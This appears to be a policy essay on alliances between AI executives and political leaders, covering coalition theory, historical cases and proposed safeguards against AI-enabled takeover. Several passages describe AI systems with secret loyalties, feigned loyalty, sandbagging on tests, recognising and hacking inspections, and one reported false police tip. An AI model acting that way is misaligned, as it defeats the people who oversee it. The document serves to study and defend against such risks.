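Kastner also assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The AI Futures Project says this assumption "might very well be false", and that safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be more pessimistic about alignment than their colleagues. The incidents of 2026 support these doubts. In one, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which gives an executive reason to wonder how such a model would behave in a conspiracy.

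An AI that seemed loyal to the executive might be using him and planning to discard him later. Kastner points out that a loyal AI and one only pretending to be loyal would look basically identical from outside, and hopes this risk will deter anyone tempted to try. One reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on the forum LessWrong added that an AI built to deceive on its owner's behalf already has a motive to scheme. It would also need the ability to hide goals in its successors, which it could use to pass on goals of its own.

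The AI Futures Project thinks a takeover by a chief executive becomes less likely if alignment is so hard that governments have to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would be watching what happened inside the company. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, however, the officials who move in to watch the company end up sharing its power.

### Whether anyone would notice

Kastner's scenario requires inspectors to be weak. The AI Futures Project admits that this is hard to reconcile with his assumption about alignment, because if nobody can tell what goals an AI has, the chief executive can't be sure that it is loyal to him.

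As of late 2026, existing inspections look too weak to rule this scenario out. The White House accord calls for outside auditors but sets no agreed test for them to use. Military systems get more scrutiny, since a 2026 memorandum on AI in national security requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But an AI with a secret loyalty would perform well on ordinary tests of whether a weapon or an analysis tool works.

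Officials have considered the danger, and the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" model in future. But in Kastner's story suspicion alone is not enough, because competitors inspect OpenBrain's AI too late. By then it can recognise their tests, disguise its inner workings and hack the testing equipment.

The AI Futures Project thinks a concerned government could fairly easily stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing bad goals of its own. It wants early transparency about what companies are doing, and later monitoring that covers every employee, including the chief executive. It also wants no single person or AI to understand the whole monitoring system.

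### Persuasion, and the appeal to China

Several readers on LessWrong doubted that an AI could put a chief executive in power by slightly favouring him online and undermining his opponents. One guessed that such subtle methods could raise the odds of success tenfold at most, which would not be enough if the odds were tiny to begin with. He did not think TikTok could ever have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power, and he expected the losers to notice any manipulation strong enough to work. Another did not see how nudging large groups of people could make a particular person do a particular thing.

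Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its messages to each individual and coordinate its influence on everyone at once, so it might need only the political skill of the best humans. He also stressed that the chief executive would already be rich and famous. The first critic eventually agreed that the plan would probably work if the AI were wildly superhuman at politics, as it is in *AI 2027*, but remained sceptical that it would work with a weaker AI.

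This objection weakens the end of the story more than the beginning, because the committee and the merger don't require the extraordinary persuasion that the rise of a shogun does. *AI 2027* similarly says that its own plot would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. An executive who got only as far as the merger would already have removed his American competitors with the government's help.

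Of the scenarios' assumptions, rivalry with China best fits conditions in late 2026. All three stories use it to justify the merger or the council, and in each it makes caution look dangerous. Sacks and industry leaders made the same argument, without help from superhuman AI, against the planned 90-day review of new models.

### Later scenarios

Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of AI coding agents in early 2026. Alexander has worked with the group and helped write Kastner's story, so he is not a neutral judge. An accurate software forecast is also weak evidence for the political predictions, and the fictional committee does not meet until October 2027.

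In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan to avoid these outcomes. *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). In a LessWrong discussion, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors conceded that the two governments could begin it and then switch to a more authoritarian version. He replied that other plans have the same weakness, and that this one at least puts advanced AI in more hands and lets the public see more of what is happening.

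Other writers treat the number of leading developers as an open question. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sorts its scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. A reader of Kastner's story asked for versions in which the president, rather than the chief executive, seizes power, in which two or three companies are equally strong, or in which committee members fight one another. None of the three stories has a president who learns that the AI is loyal to an executive and asks for a share of power instead of stopping him.

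## What each partner brings, and why such alliances break

Four questions help compare the real cases: what each side gave, what each got, who could end the arrangement, and what outlasted it. Each side mostly got what the other gave, so two columns of the table cover the first two questions.

| Case | What the leader's side got | What the business side got | Who could most easily end it | What outlasted it |
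|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate in the United States | Credit for $500 billion of planned investment | Publicity, and federal help with the Ohio site | The companies | Still running, with a 20-year lease in Ohio |
| Stargate UAE | A diplomatic success and promised investment | Export licences for chips | Trump's officials | Still running |
| Musk and DOGE | Election money and loyal engineers | Authority over agencies and access to their data | Trump | SpaceX's contracts and some of the staff |
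| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Claude, with two uses excluded | Military contracts | Either side | A blacklisting and a court fight over it |
| White House accord | An answer to worried voters | Continued self-regulation | Either side | Still running |
| Russian bankers | Loans, and support for Yeltsin's re-election | State companies at low prices | The president | Most of the fortunes, but not Yukos |
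| Jack Ma | Economic growth and prestige | Light regulation | The party | Ma's fortune, but not his control of Ant |
| East India Company | Yearly payments to the Treasury | A trade monopoly and the right to raise troops | Parliament | Dividends until 1874 |

In five of the eight cases, the political side could end the arrangement more easily than the business side could. The exceptions depended on what the business side owned and how hard it was to replace. Private leases keep the American Stargate sites going whether or not Trump is pleased with Altman. Even where the political side had the advantage, it could not always act on it quickly, as Trump found with SpaceX and Parliament found with the East India Company.

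Leaders regained the authority they had lent, but property mostly stayed with its new owners. Yukos is the main exception, because Russian courts did not protect Khodorkovsky's ownership once the government turned against him.

Investors seem to know that part of a company's value can depend on one politician. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, cites a study of firms with ties to Suharto, who ruled Indonesia until 1998. When bad news came out about his health, their share prices fell further than those of less-connected firms.

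The leaders' gains are harder to see. In most of the American cases, they got credit or campaign support, which any large industry can offer. Only DOGE and the Russian bankers' support for Yeltsin clearly gave a leader power he would otherwise have lacked.

Personal feelings explain little about when these relationships broke or recovered. Putin turned on men who had done much more for his predecessor than for him. Musk and Trump made up before a difficult election, and Xi received Ma again when China's economy was weak. Each side kept its promises while it needed the other, which gives them little reason to trust each other if either expects that need to end.

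### Promises that nobody can enforce

Alliances between AI executives and political leaders face what political scientists call a commitment problem. Both parties would gain from a deal, but they cannot trust each other to keep it once the balance of power shifts. Suppose an executive builds AI for a president in return for lasting influence. Once the president has the AI, he has less reason to keep listening to the executive. If the executive gets his influence first, he can hold back the next model until the president offers more.

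The problem is worst in dictatorships. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik distinguishes two dangers for a dictator, one from the people he rules and the other from the generals, party officials and business elites who help him rule. No independent authority can make a dictator and his allies keep their agreements, and either side may settle a dispute by violence.

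Svolik found that most overthrown dictators fell to their own allies. He counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means, which excludes those who died naturally, lost an election or gave way to an heir. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign governments removed 16.

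Svolik calls every removal by an insider a coup, even if no soldiers took part. He includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The figures cover only leaders who fell, so they don't mean that two-thirds of dictators' allies rebel. They also leave out rulers like Stalin, who destroyed their allies and then died in office.

A dictator can gain the upper hand over his allies gradually. They could threaten to overthrow him but aren't sure they would succeed, so they let him take a little power at a time if each loss seems too small to justify the risk. After several such steps, they may be too weak to stop him. Svolik models this struggle in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* and finds two kinds of dictatorship: contested ones, where the allies can still threaten the ruler, and established ones, where they can't. Established rulers usually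 leave office for reasons unconnected with their allies, such as a stroke or a foreign invasion.

An American president and an AI executive are in a much safer position. Courts will enforce a lease between them, and neither expects the other to have him killed. But many of the favours they might offer each other, perhaps including those that add most to each side's power, are not legally enforceable. If the president fails to speed up a permit or drop an investigation, or the executive stops supporting the president's party, the other can't sue.

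A company might also lose its leverage gradually. It might accept a broader clause in one contract, then let officials run its model on government computers, then help them learn to adapt it without the company's staff. No single concession would be worth a public fight, but after the third the government might no longer need the company.

### Patience and partial remedies

People who expect a partner to turn against them may refuse a deal that could have helped both sides. Egorov and Sonin show this with an autocrat who would gain from sharing some power with the middle class but fears that the middle class would then take the rest.

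Their arithmetic can be adapted to an executive, with invented numbers. Suppose independence is worth 10 to the executive every year, while an alliance is worth 20 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the leader then takes over the technology. The executive values each year's income at a fraction β of the same income a year earlier, so permanent independence is worth 10 ÷ (1 − β) in total. If β is 0.4, independence is worth about 17 and the executive chooses the alliance. If β is 0.9, independence is worth 100 and he refuses, though he would accept if the leader could make a binding promise to pay 20 every year.

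The break-even value of β is 0.5, so only impatient executives join. A race makes executives impatient, because one who thinks that a single company will win within two years has little reason to care how a president might treat him in ten.

Rulers have found partial remedies. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which supporters back a leader only while he respects agreed limits on his authority. Without those limits, they could not expect him to reward them for help already given. Svolik found that committees and ruling councils can partly serve the same purpose if they meet regularly under formal rules. Members see more of what the others are doing, so they are less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding, and they all notice if the ruler stops following the rules.

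Members of the fictional committee in *AI 2027* can read one another's conversations with the AI, which would help them watch each other closely. The committee's rules do much less for people outside it. An alliance is likely to last longer when its partners can monitor each other, and that is worse for anyone it was formed against.

### Why able allies are dangerous

A leader also has to choose whom to trust. Egorov and Sonin explain why dictators often surround themselves with loyal but mediocre people. In their model, a ruler relies on a lieutenant to judge whether a plot against him is serious. Weak plots always fail, but strong ones succeed if the lieutenant joins them. The ruler can punish the lieutenant for joining a plot only if it fails.

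Good judgement makes a lieutenant useful to a ruler, but it also means that plotters can win him over with a smaller bribe. Suppose half of all plots are strong. An incompetent lieutenant can't tell which, so he gives any plot an even chance and will join only for a bribe that outweighs the punishment he would face. A competent lieutenant recognises every strong plot as strong and four out of five weak plots as weak. When a plot looks strong to him, it is strong 83 percent of the time, so he will join for a bribe worth a fifth as much.

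The survey cites evidence that during China's Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, the most competent members of the elite were more likely to lose their posts, and mediocre people replaced them. After Mao's death, according to one study it cites, the party largely avoided this by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them through its own ranks.

A president faces a version of this choice with AI suppliers. The company that builds the best AI model probably also knows best what it is worth and when the government cannot do without it. A less capable supplier has more reason to be agreeable. The Pentagon was willing to give up Claude, which it was using heavily in a war, for suppliers that would accept its terms. That decision had other causes too, but the theoretical model would predict it from a leader who worries about control.

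### Why three can be steadier than two

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, worked out which groups can hold together when nobody can make a binding promise. They published a later version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In its simplest form, the model has these assumptions:

- Each member has a known amount of power.
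- Any group with more than half of the coalition's total power can expel everyone else.
- People who have been expelled never return.
- The members who remain at the end divide the gains in proportion to their power.
- Everyone thinks ahead to what will happen after an expulsion.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no members can profitably expel the others. A smaller group within it will do so if that group has a majority of the power and would itself be self-enforcing. One person alone is always self-enforcing, because there is nobody left to expel.

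If two partners have power 4 and 5, the stronger has more than half of the total of 9, so he expels the weaker and keeps everything. The same happens to any two partners unless their power is exactly equal. The weaker one has no protection, even if the two like each other and gain a great deal from working together.

If a third member with power 3 joins, the total is 12, so no member has a majority alone, but any two do together. Any two could therefore expel the third, but in the model, whether they do depends on what would happen next to the remaining pair.

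| Expulsion | What follows | Who should refuse to take part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 expel 3 | 5 expels 4 | The member with 4, who would lose a third of the gains |
| 3 and 5 expel 4 | 5 expels 3 | The member with 3, who would lose a quarter |
| 3 and 4 expel 5 | 4 expels 3 | The member with 3, who would lose a quarter |

If two of the three members expelled the third, the weaker of the two would be expelled next. He therefore protects the third member out of self-interest, and the three stay together. This holds as long as no member has more power than the other two combined. With powers of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest member expels both of the others. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that ruling councils of three should be more common than councils of two.

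Being the strongest is not always an advantage. If a member with power 10 joins the three with 3, 4 and 5, those three expel him, because they have 12 between them and already know they form a stable group. If a fifth member with power 20 also joins, the group is stable again. The other four have a combined 22 and could expel him, but the member with 10 refuses because he would be expelled next.

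Acemoglu and colleagues use these five numbers to tell the story of Stalin's succession. Stalin has 20 and Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, has 10. Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin have the rest. Beria is safe while Stalin lives, but after Stalin's death in 1953 the three weakest men get rid of him. This matches what happened, although the numbers were presumably chosen to fit.

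### Who the third party is in a democracy

Acemoglu and colleagues wrote about regimes without democratic institutions. Applying their model to a president and an AI executive goes beyond their findings, and nobody can measure such people's power on a single scale. It is still useful to ask who is in the third member's position.

Courts are the most obvious candidate for a third power that could protect the executive from the leader. Suppose the leader has 5 units of power, the executive 4 and the courts 3. The leader and the executive might both like to be rid of judges who delay data centres or block the use of personal records. But without the courts, the executive would be alone with a stronger partner, so he has a selfish reason to defend them even when they rule against him. Anthropic needed a federal judge within two weeks of its break with the Pentagon. The Russian bankers, who had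 gained from rigged auctions, later found that the law did not help them.

A legislature could fill the same role. It can withhold funding, summon witnesses and pass laws that a president can't easily undo. But it is a weak third party when the president's party controls it and its members fear him.

Competing companies weaken any single executive's position by giving the leader someone else to buy from, but they could also help an executive resist a demand if they joined in refusing it. An executive who persuades a president to merge all AI development under his own company gets rid of his competitors, but also makes his company the only one left to seize.

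The third party only has to make up the difference in strength between the partners. If the leader has 5 and the executive 4, anything above 1 is enough to stop the leader from acting alone. If the leader has 8 and the executive 2, the third party needs more than 6. Courts and legislatures can therefore protect an executive from a president most easily when the two are nearly equal, and least reliably when the executive is much weaker and most needs protection.

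An executive also has to realise all this in time. Berezovsky was an experienced political operator with plenty to lose, yet he helped Putin come to power, so it would be unwise to count on today's executives showing more foresight.

### Where the model fails

In the United States, constitutional limits prevent a president from expelling an executive, even a less powerful one, from the economy. When Hegseth banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic, Judge Lin struck down the ban.

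One way to represent such limits is to require two-thirds of the power for expulsion instead of half. Partners with 4 and 5 are then safe from each other, because 5 is only 56 percent of 9. But rules that protect the partners from each other can leave everyone else more exposed. If a third member has 3, the two stronger members together have 75 percent of the total, enough to expel him, and neither has to fear the other afterwards.

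Democracies have a natural safeguard against this. Courts and legislatures provide most of the rules that protect a president and an executive from each other, so the partners would lose that protection if they pushed those institutions aside. The safeguard would fail if they found another way to bind each other.

In the model, everyone also knows how strong everyone else is. Real partners often learn this by making threats, as Trump and Musk did in June 2025. AI could make a partner's strength even harder to judge. Forethought's paper on coups points out that companies have no general duty to disclose what their internal AI models can do, and that an AI model could deliberately underperform on tests to hide its ability. A president who had never seen an executive's best system could badly misjudge that executive's strength.

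Another of the model's assumptions, that people who lose power never come back, doesn't hold where there are elections. Egorov and Sonin contrast the model's permanent expulsions with democracies, where coalitions keep forming and dissolving. For example, an American executive who loses one president's favour can wait for the next president.

Even in dictatorships, politics is often less ruthless than a winner-take-all fight. The survey cites research on elites in China and sub-Saharan Africa that found factions coexisted because none could defeat the rest. African ruling coalitions also tended to be fairly large and to include ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. This fits the model's prediction that large groups can be stable, but that prediction is very sensitive to the exact numbers. For instance, the model predicts that a group of seven equally powerful members is stable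 but a group of eight is not. This makes it unsuitable for forecasting how long a particular alliance will last.

### How AI could make allies replaceable

A dictator's allies are safe only while he needs them, and Forethought argues that advanced AI could end that need. A person who seized power with human help could later replace all his helpers, including his closest allies, with loyal AI systems. Forethought warns that this would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree, because the ruler could then act entirely as he wished.

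Replacing soldiers, officials and police with machines that obeyed only the ruler would also remove his allies' main defence. In Svolik's account, allies restrain a ruler by threatening to rebel, and for that they need people in those jobs who will follow them. Without that threat, the ruler could move very quickly from a contested dictatorship to an established one. He would also no longer have to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones, because a machine could be both.

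The earlier numbers illustrate the danger to an executive. Suppose the leader has 5, the executive 4 and the courts 3, and the executive supplies AI that raises the leader's power to 8. The leader then has more than the other two combined and can discard them both. An executive who expected this would keep the AI to himself, or join the courts in restraining the leader while their combined 7 still exceeded the leader's 5. Or he might supply the AI but secretly make it loyal to himself.

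The AI supplier may therefore be the last ally a leader can safely replace. He can use AI to replace a general or a minister, but someone has to build that AI, repair it and confirm whom it obeys. To manage without the supplier, the leader would need his own copies of the models, enough computing power to run them and experts who could inspect them. He would also need much the same access that Forethought recommends for auditors, which covers a model's inner workings, its training data and ideally its training code.

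Even that would not be enough for long if the company kept improving its models while the leader's copies did not improve. But if AI could do the research, the leader might be able to continue without the company.

### How a supplier could become impossible to replace

An executive can try to make his company so useful that no government could drop it. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes how this might happen in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Governments that want growth and fear foreign competitors give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use this advantage to buy other companies until they have absorbed much of the economy, including energy and logistics. Because of security concerns, they also become partnerships with the state.

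At that point, Carvalho argues, the AI industry could do the equivalent of calling a national strike against a country. It could also harm a firm it disliked by denying it essential software. He presents this as an unlikely extreme, and it depends on how hard the leading models are to copy. If others could catch up cheaply, a company that withdrew its service would mostly lose customers to them.

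Military dependence might be harder to escape. Forethought fears that the armed forces could come to rely on one company with a long lead over its rivals. A government could not then easily have a second supplier inspect the first one's work, because the second supplier's AI might be too weak to understand it.

Becoming this important is risky for the executive, because a government may want to own a company it cannot replace. A seizure is less likely to work if the company's value depends on its engineers, since officials can take data centres and model files but can't force people to have good ideas. Automating the research would make the company more valuable but also easier to seize, because the government would need the cooperation of fewer engineers.

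### Competing suppliers, and AI that enforces a deal

Competition weakens each executive, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Forethought recommends that governments use AI from several independent projects to develop military systems, mainly so that one company's secret loyalty cannot spread through all those systems.

That advice is good protection against an executive who plots a coup, but it does little to stop a president who does. If five companies all accept the same clause, the president has five sources of AI that will do what he asks. On its own, the advice would shift power from companies to the head of state. Forethought therefore pairs it with a second rule, that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them.

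AI might also solve the partners' own commitment problem. A dictator and his allies have nobody to enforce their agreements, but an AI system might be able to. The leader and the executive might train and inspect it together, and have it refuse any order that only one of them had given. The committee in *AI 2027* similarly requires every member to approve changes to how the AI behaves.

Nobody knows whether such a system could be made reliable, and each side would have to believe the other had not tampered with it. If it worked, the partners would no longer need the courts to protect them from each other. The alliance could then be as stable, and as dangerous to everyone outside it, as the pair with 4 and 5 under the two-thirds rule.

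### Who would come out ahead

The leader is likely to win if several companies offer models of similar quality, the government can run and inspect them on its own computers, and the armed forces still obey the president's office. In that case the executive would probably lose his influence but keep his money, much as Ma did. In late 2026 most of these conditions hold for language models in the United States. The government is weakest on inspection because it still relies heavily on the companies to explain their own systems.

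An executive is in a stronger position if his company has a long lead over competitors and runs its models in its own data centres, where he can cut off access. It also helps him if only his staff can check what the AI is loyal to. Another advantage is that he can expect to keep his job after the president leaves. No model developer has all of these advantages today. Musk comes closest, because of SpaceX rather than Grok.

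Neither partner gains an advantage over the other if courts, legislators and competing companies keep enough power to side with the weaker one. The two might still cooperate for years, but each would have to keep offering the other something, and voters could remove the political leader from office.

Both could also lose to the AI if it had only pretended to be loyal. A leader and an executive busy watching each other would be less likely to notice the pretense.

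## Should rankings list alliances as a separate candidate?

Anyone who ranks the people most likely to seize power with AI has to decide how to treat a takeover by two of them together. Forethought's list of likely plotters has no entry for a partnership. A ranking could count each alliance under its stronger partner, list the alliance as a separate candidate, or list only individuals and record alliances as one way any of them might gain power. The choice matters because a list of candidates helps people decide which safeguards to build first.

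### Counting only the stronger partner

A ranking of possible rulers should arguably name whoever would ultimately make the decisions, and that is unlikely to be two people. Partners tend to fall out when there is nobody to keep the peace between them, and AI would make it easier for the stronger partner to discard the weaker one.

In an early 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Davidson and Rob Wiblin compared how a misaligned AI might use an ambitious human to how Spanish conquistadors used local groups. A few hundred conquistadors took over countries with millions of people, partly by helping some groups gain power over others, and cut those groups out once they held a central position. Human partners can treat each other the same way. The conquistadors needed their local allies, but a list of who ended up ruling would omit them.

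The AI Futures Project counts Kastner's story as a takeover by a chief executive, although the country in the story still has a president.

Counting only the stronger partner in each alliance also keeps the list short. Four kinds of actor (for example, executives, heads of state, military officers and foreign governments) can form six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. Listing every combination would add eleven entries to the original four.

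The difficulty is knowing in advance which partner will win. Trump could take back Musk's authority over federal agencies, but his officials could not do without SpaceX's rockets, so even with hindsight it is hard to say which man was stronger in June 2025. The balance of power can also change after the deal begins if the executive supplies AI that strengthens the leader. And partners can do lasting damage before they fall out, as when DOGE staff helped dismantle USAID while Trump and Musk were still on good terms.

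### Listing the pair

Someone who scores candidates one at a time on means, motive and opportunity may underrate both partners. The executive scores low on opportunity and the leader scores low on means, so each could look like a modest risk alone, but together they would have both the means and the opportunity.

An alliance might also become dangerous sooner than either partner alone. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (July 2025), Davidson said that a plot based on secret loyalties more or less requires AI that can do most AI research, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He also considered a coup with more limited drones and robots, where the difficulty is explaining why the regular armed forces would not simply take back control. He thought such a coup would probably need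 some further source of legitimacy, such as a sitting president who supported it and pressed the military not to intervene.

Davidson did not say who the plotters would be. If they ran an AI company, this would be an alliance between an executive and a political leader, and it could succeed with AI too weak for the company to act alone.

A pair is less likely than one person to have a motive, because both people have to be willing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one leader in ten and one executive in ten would join such a plot. If a leader could approach only one executive, the chance that both were willing would be 1 percent. But six companies signed the White House accord. If each company's head independently had a one-in-ten chance of being willing, the chance that at least one was willing would be 47 percent, and the chance of a willing pair would rise to almost 5 percent. Competition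 between companies usually protects the public, but here it would give the leader more potential partners.

The calculation treats willingness as a fixed trait and ignores the danger of approaching the wrong person, who might go to the press. But neither partner has to want a coup at the start. A leader who wants obedient AI and an executive who wants contracts could reach a dangerous arrangement through a series of ordinary deals.

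Listing alliances separately would also let a ranking account for how bad each outcome would be. Davidson said in the same interview that rule by ten people would be better than rule by one, though still very bad. Ten people represent more moral views and have to compromise, and the process that brings them to power selects a little less strongly for psychopaths. By the same reasoning, two lasting partners would be slightly better than a single dictator, but that advantage would disappear if one partner discarded the other.

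The weakness of this approach is that it singles out executives and presidents. They are an obvious match, but a president could also conspire with generals, and an executive with a foreign government.

### Recording alliances as a route

A third approach is to keep individuals as the candidates and ask whether each would act alone or with help, and from whom. Forethought's paper already sorts coups by method as well as by actor. Its four methods for a coup with military AI are a faulty chain of command, secret loyalties, hacking, and a rapid secret build-up of weapons. An alliance is not among them, though the paper describes its list as incomplete. A partner could make any of the four easier. For example, a president could approve the faulty chain of command, and a company could supply the hacking tools.

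Recording alliances for every pair makes it easier to see that they face different obstacles.

| Partners | What the partnership adds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Executive and head of state | AI on one side, lawful authority on the other | Each may expect the other to break the deal |
| Executive and military officers | AI, and people who can get it into the armed forces | The president and other officers may find out |
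| Head of state and military officers | Force and a claim to legitimacy | They still need a source of advanced AI |
| Two executives | Influence over AI from more than one supplier | Either can expose the other |
| A government and foreign politicians | Advanced AI for politicians who have none | The politicians depend on a foreign power |
| A person and a misaligned AI | Human permissions and AI planning | The AI may be planning to take over itself |

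Davidson told Wiblin that if someone at one company made its AI secretly loyal, there would be no particular reason to expect the same of a second company's AI, which would probably refuse to cooperate. He also imagined the United States giving particular politicians in India exclusive access to superintelligent AI to help them gain power.

This approach treats all pairs alike and doesn't require guessing which partner will dominate. But it produces a grid instead of a ranking. To find the largest danger, readers still have to add up the cells, which means deciding where to count the joint cases.

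### How the counting changes a ranking

Suppose, using invented figures, that an executive acting without a leader has a 3 percent chance of taking power over some period, a leader acting without an executive has a 4 percent chance, and the two acting jointly have a 5 percent chance. At most one of these can happen, so the total is 12 percent. To show the effect on other candidates, suppose military officers acting alone have a 6 percent chance, which brings the total to 18 percent.

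| Where the joint cases go | Executive | Leader | Alliance | Officers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under both partners | 8 | 9 | no entry | 6 | 23 |
| Under the leader only | 3 | 9 | no entry | 6 | 18 |
| In a separate entry | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 18 |

The officers rank third in the top row, second in the middle row and first in the bottom row, although nothing about them has changed. Depending on the row, an executive can look almost as dangerous as a leader or only a third as dangerous.

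The top row adds up to 23 because it counts the joint cases twice. Its 8 percent for the executive is correct as the chance that an executive will be involved in a takeover. The chance that an executive or a leader takes power is 8 plus 9 minus the 5 they share, or 12 percent. Davidson faced this problem on AXRP when he wondered whether to add the company route to the presidential one. The sum is too high if each figure already includes joint coups and too low if neither does.

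Multiplying the two percentages would also be a mistake when estimating the joint cases, because multiplication works only for unrelated events and partners seek each other out. Eight percent of 9 percent is about 0.7 percent, far below the 5 percent assumed here.

Counting the stronger partner in each joint case doesn't require giving every case to the leader. If the leader would prove stronger in three cases out of five, the leader gets 7 percent, the officers stay at 6 and the executive gets 5. This version follows the approach most faithfully, but it requires another guess, about how often the leader would be the stronger partner.

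These differences affect how effective a safeguard seems. A measure that halved solo takeovers by executives would lower the total by 1.5 points, though a reader of the top row might expect 4. Halving the joint cases would lower it by 2.5 points, which is obvious only when they have a separate entry.

### What published estimates cover

Davidson and the AI Futures Project have both given estimates, but neither separates joint takeovers from solo ones, and they measure different things.

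In his early 2025 conversation with Wiblin, Davidson said any number would be made up, but he was not confident enough to put the chance that a tiny group would seize control of the United States below 1 percent. In the July interview, he guessed about 10 percent over the next 30 years. He thought existing political trends without AI would give around 2 percent, so AI accounts for most of his estimate. For the next five years, he said only that there was a risk. On AXRP the following month, he again said 10 percent, without a time limit, and said his figure for a takeover by AI itself was about the same.

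His estimate should include coups by a company and a president together, since it covers AI-enabled coups of any kind, but he does not say how much these joint coups add to it. In July he named companies and the executive branch as the main threats, calling the companies unconstrained and the executive branch poorly constrained.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI does not take over first. The range reflects disagreement within the team. Someone who, like Davidson, puts the chance of AI takeover at 10 percent would multiply by 0.9 to get an overall chance of 1.8 to 18 percent. With a 50 percent chance of AI takeover, the overall chance would be 1 to 10 percent.

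Even after that adjustment, the two estimates cannot be ranked against each other, because the AI Futures Project's estimate is for a chief executive effectively ruling the world, while Davidson's figures are for a coup in the United States by anyone.

The AI Futures Project adds that the probability is larger if one includes a cabal of more than one person, but does not say how much larger. An executive and a president who knowingly shared power would presumably count as a cabal. If the president were only a figurehead, as in Kastner's story, the partnership would count as a takeover by the executive. A cabal could also turn into such a takeover over time.

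Kastner's note compares lone plotters with small groups. A group has more ways to get at a company's systems, and it may already include people who might otherwise have reported the plot. But powerful AI may largely remove the need for human allies. Kastner leans towards the lone ruler because so many modern dictatorships seem to fit that description.

That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a dictator may gain power over his allies only gradually, as Svolik showed. A regime that looks like one person's work after twenty years may have needed several people to get started, and outsiders have the best chance of stopping it early on.

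### Which safeguards survive an alliance

The practical argument for a separate entry is that an alliance can defeat safeguards that would stop either partner alone. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many protections on the way to power. It has more confidence in protections that nobody can remove unilaterally, such as technically enforced terms of service and government oversight, but two allies could work together to remove them.

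| Safeguard | Who has to make it work | Effect of an alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company and the government | The partners can rewrite them |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Auditors with access to the company's systems | They can still find hidden loyalties, but open ones may pass |
| Several suppliers | Companies outside the alliance, and a government willing to use them | The leader can favour the ally unless the law prevents it |
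| Oversight by the executive branch | Officials who answer to the leader | It mostly fails |
| Oversight by legislators | Elected members, including the opposition | It can survive |
| Shared control of military AI | Several officers, possibly with a judge | It survives while they keep a real veto |

Forethought considers contracts especially promising because they are fairly easy to put in place. A contract could let either side veto a particularly dangerous use. In the July interview, Davidson suggested that a company might win such a clause by telling the government that nobody can guarantee the safety of very powerful AI without monitoring it for unintended behaviour. That monitoring would also reveal an official giving the AI illegal orders. He added that it is not really legitimate for private companies to constrain the government, so they would need to word the clause carefully.

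All of this assumes the company wants the clause. Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude held only because Amodei refused to drop them. An allied executive would have no reason to insist on them, and the two sides could amend the contract without telling anyone.

Audits do better, but they look for secret loyalties, which an alliance may not need. An executive who plots alone has to hide whom the AI obeys. One who works with a president can deliver AI that openly puts the president's orders first, and the auditor would find nothing hidden. The audit might even help the alliance by assuring the president that the AI isn't secretly loyal to the executive. To be useful against both partners, auditors would also have to check for open loyalty to one person and report to somebody outside the partnership.

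*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of early December 2026, the Super Intelligence Force had given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline turns a vague promise in the White House accord into a requirement with a date. But the companies hire the auditors and the president's task force sets the deadline, so an allied executive and president would have influence over both. Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. In July 2025 Davidson said that no outside organisation was yet working on certifying AI systems as free of hidden loyalties.

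Davidson described on AXRP how two suppliers could check each other. One company's AI might control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down, and the two would also audit each other for secret loyalties. This is a good defence against a plot inside one company, but a president allied with that company could decline to give the competitor the off switch. Davidson also thought several companies might be in a weak position if a president demanded AI without guardrails. A law requiring more than one supplier would be harder for a president to ignore than an ordinary purchasing policy.

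If the government merged the leading companies, there would be no second supplier. Davidson said a carefully designed central project could carry less risk of a coup than the weak rules of 2025, but that several regulated projects would probably be safer still.

Some of Forethought's other proposals hold up better because they involve people whom neither partner fully controls. They include sharing information about AI capabilities with legislators from all major parties and publishing the rules that AI systems follow. Forethought also suggests having AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. More tentatively, it proposes that fully autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. The partners could try to retrain the systems or change the rules, but if the rules were public,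 outsiders might notice.

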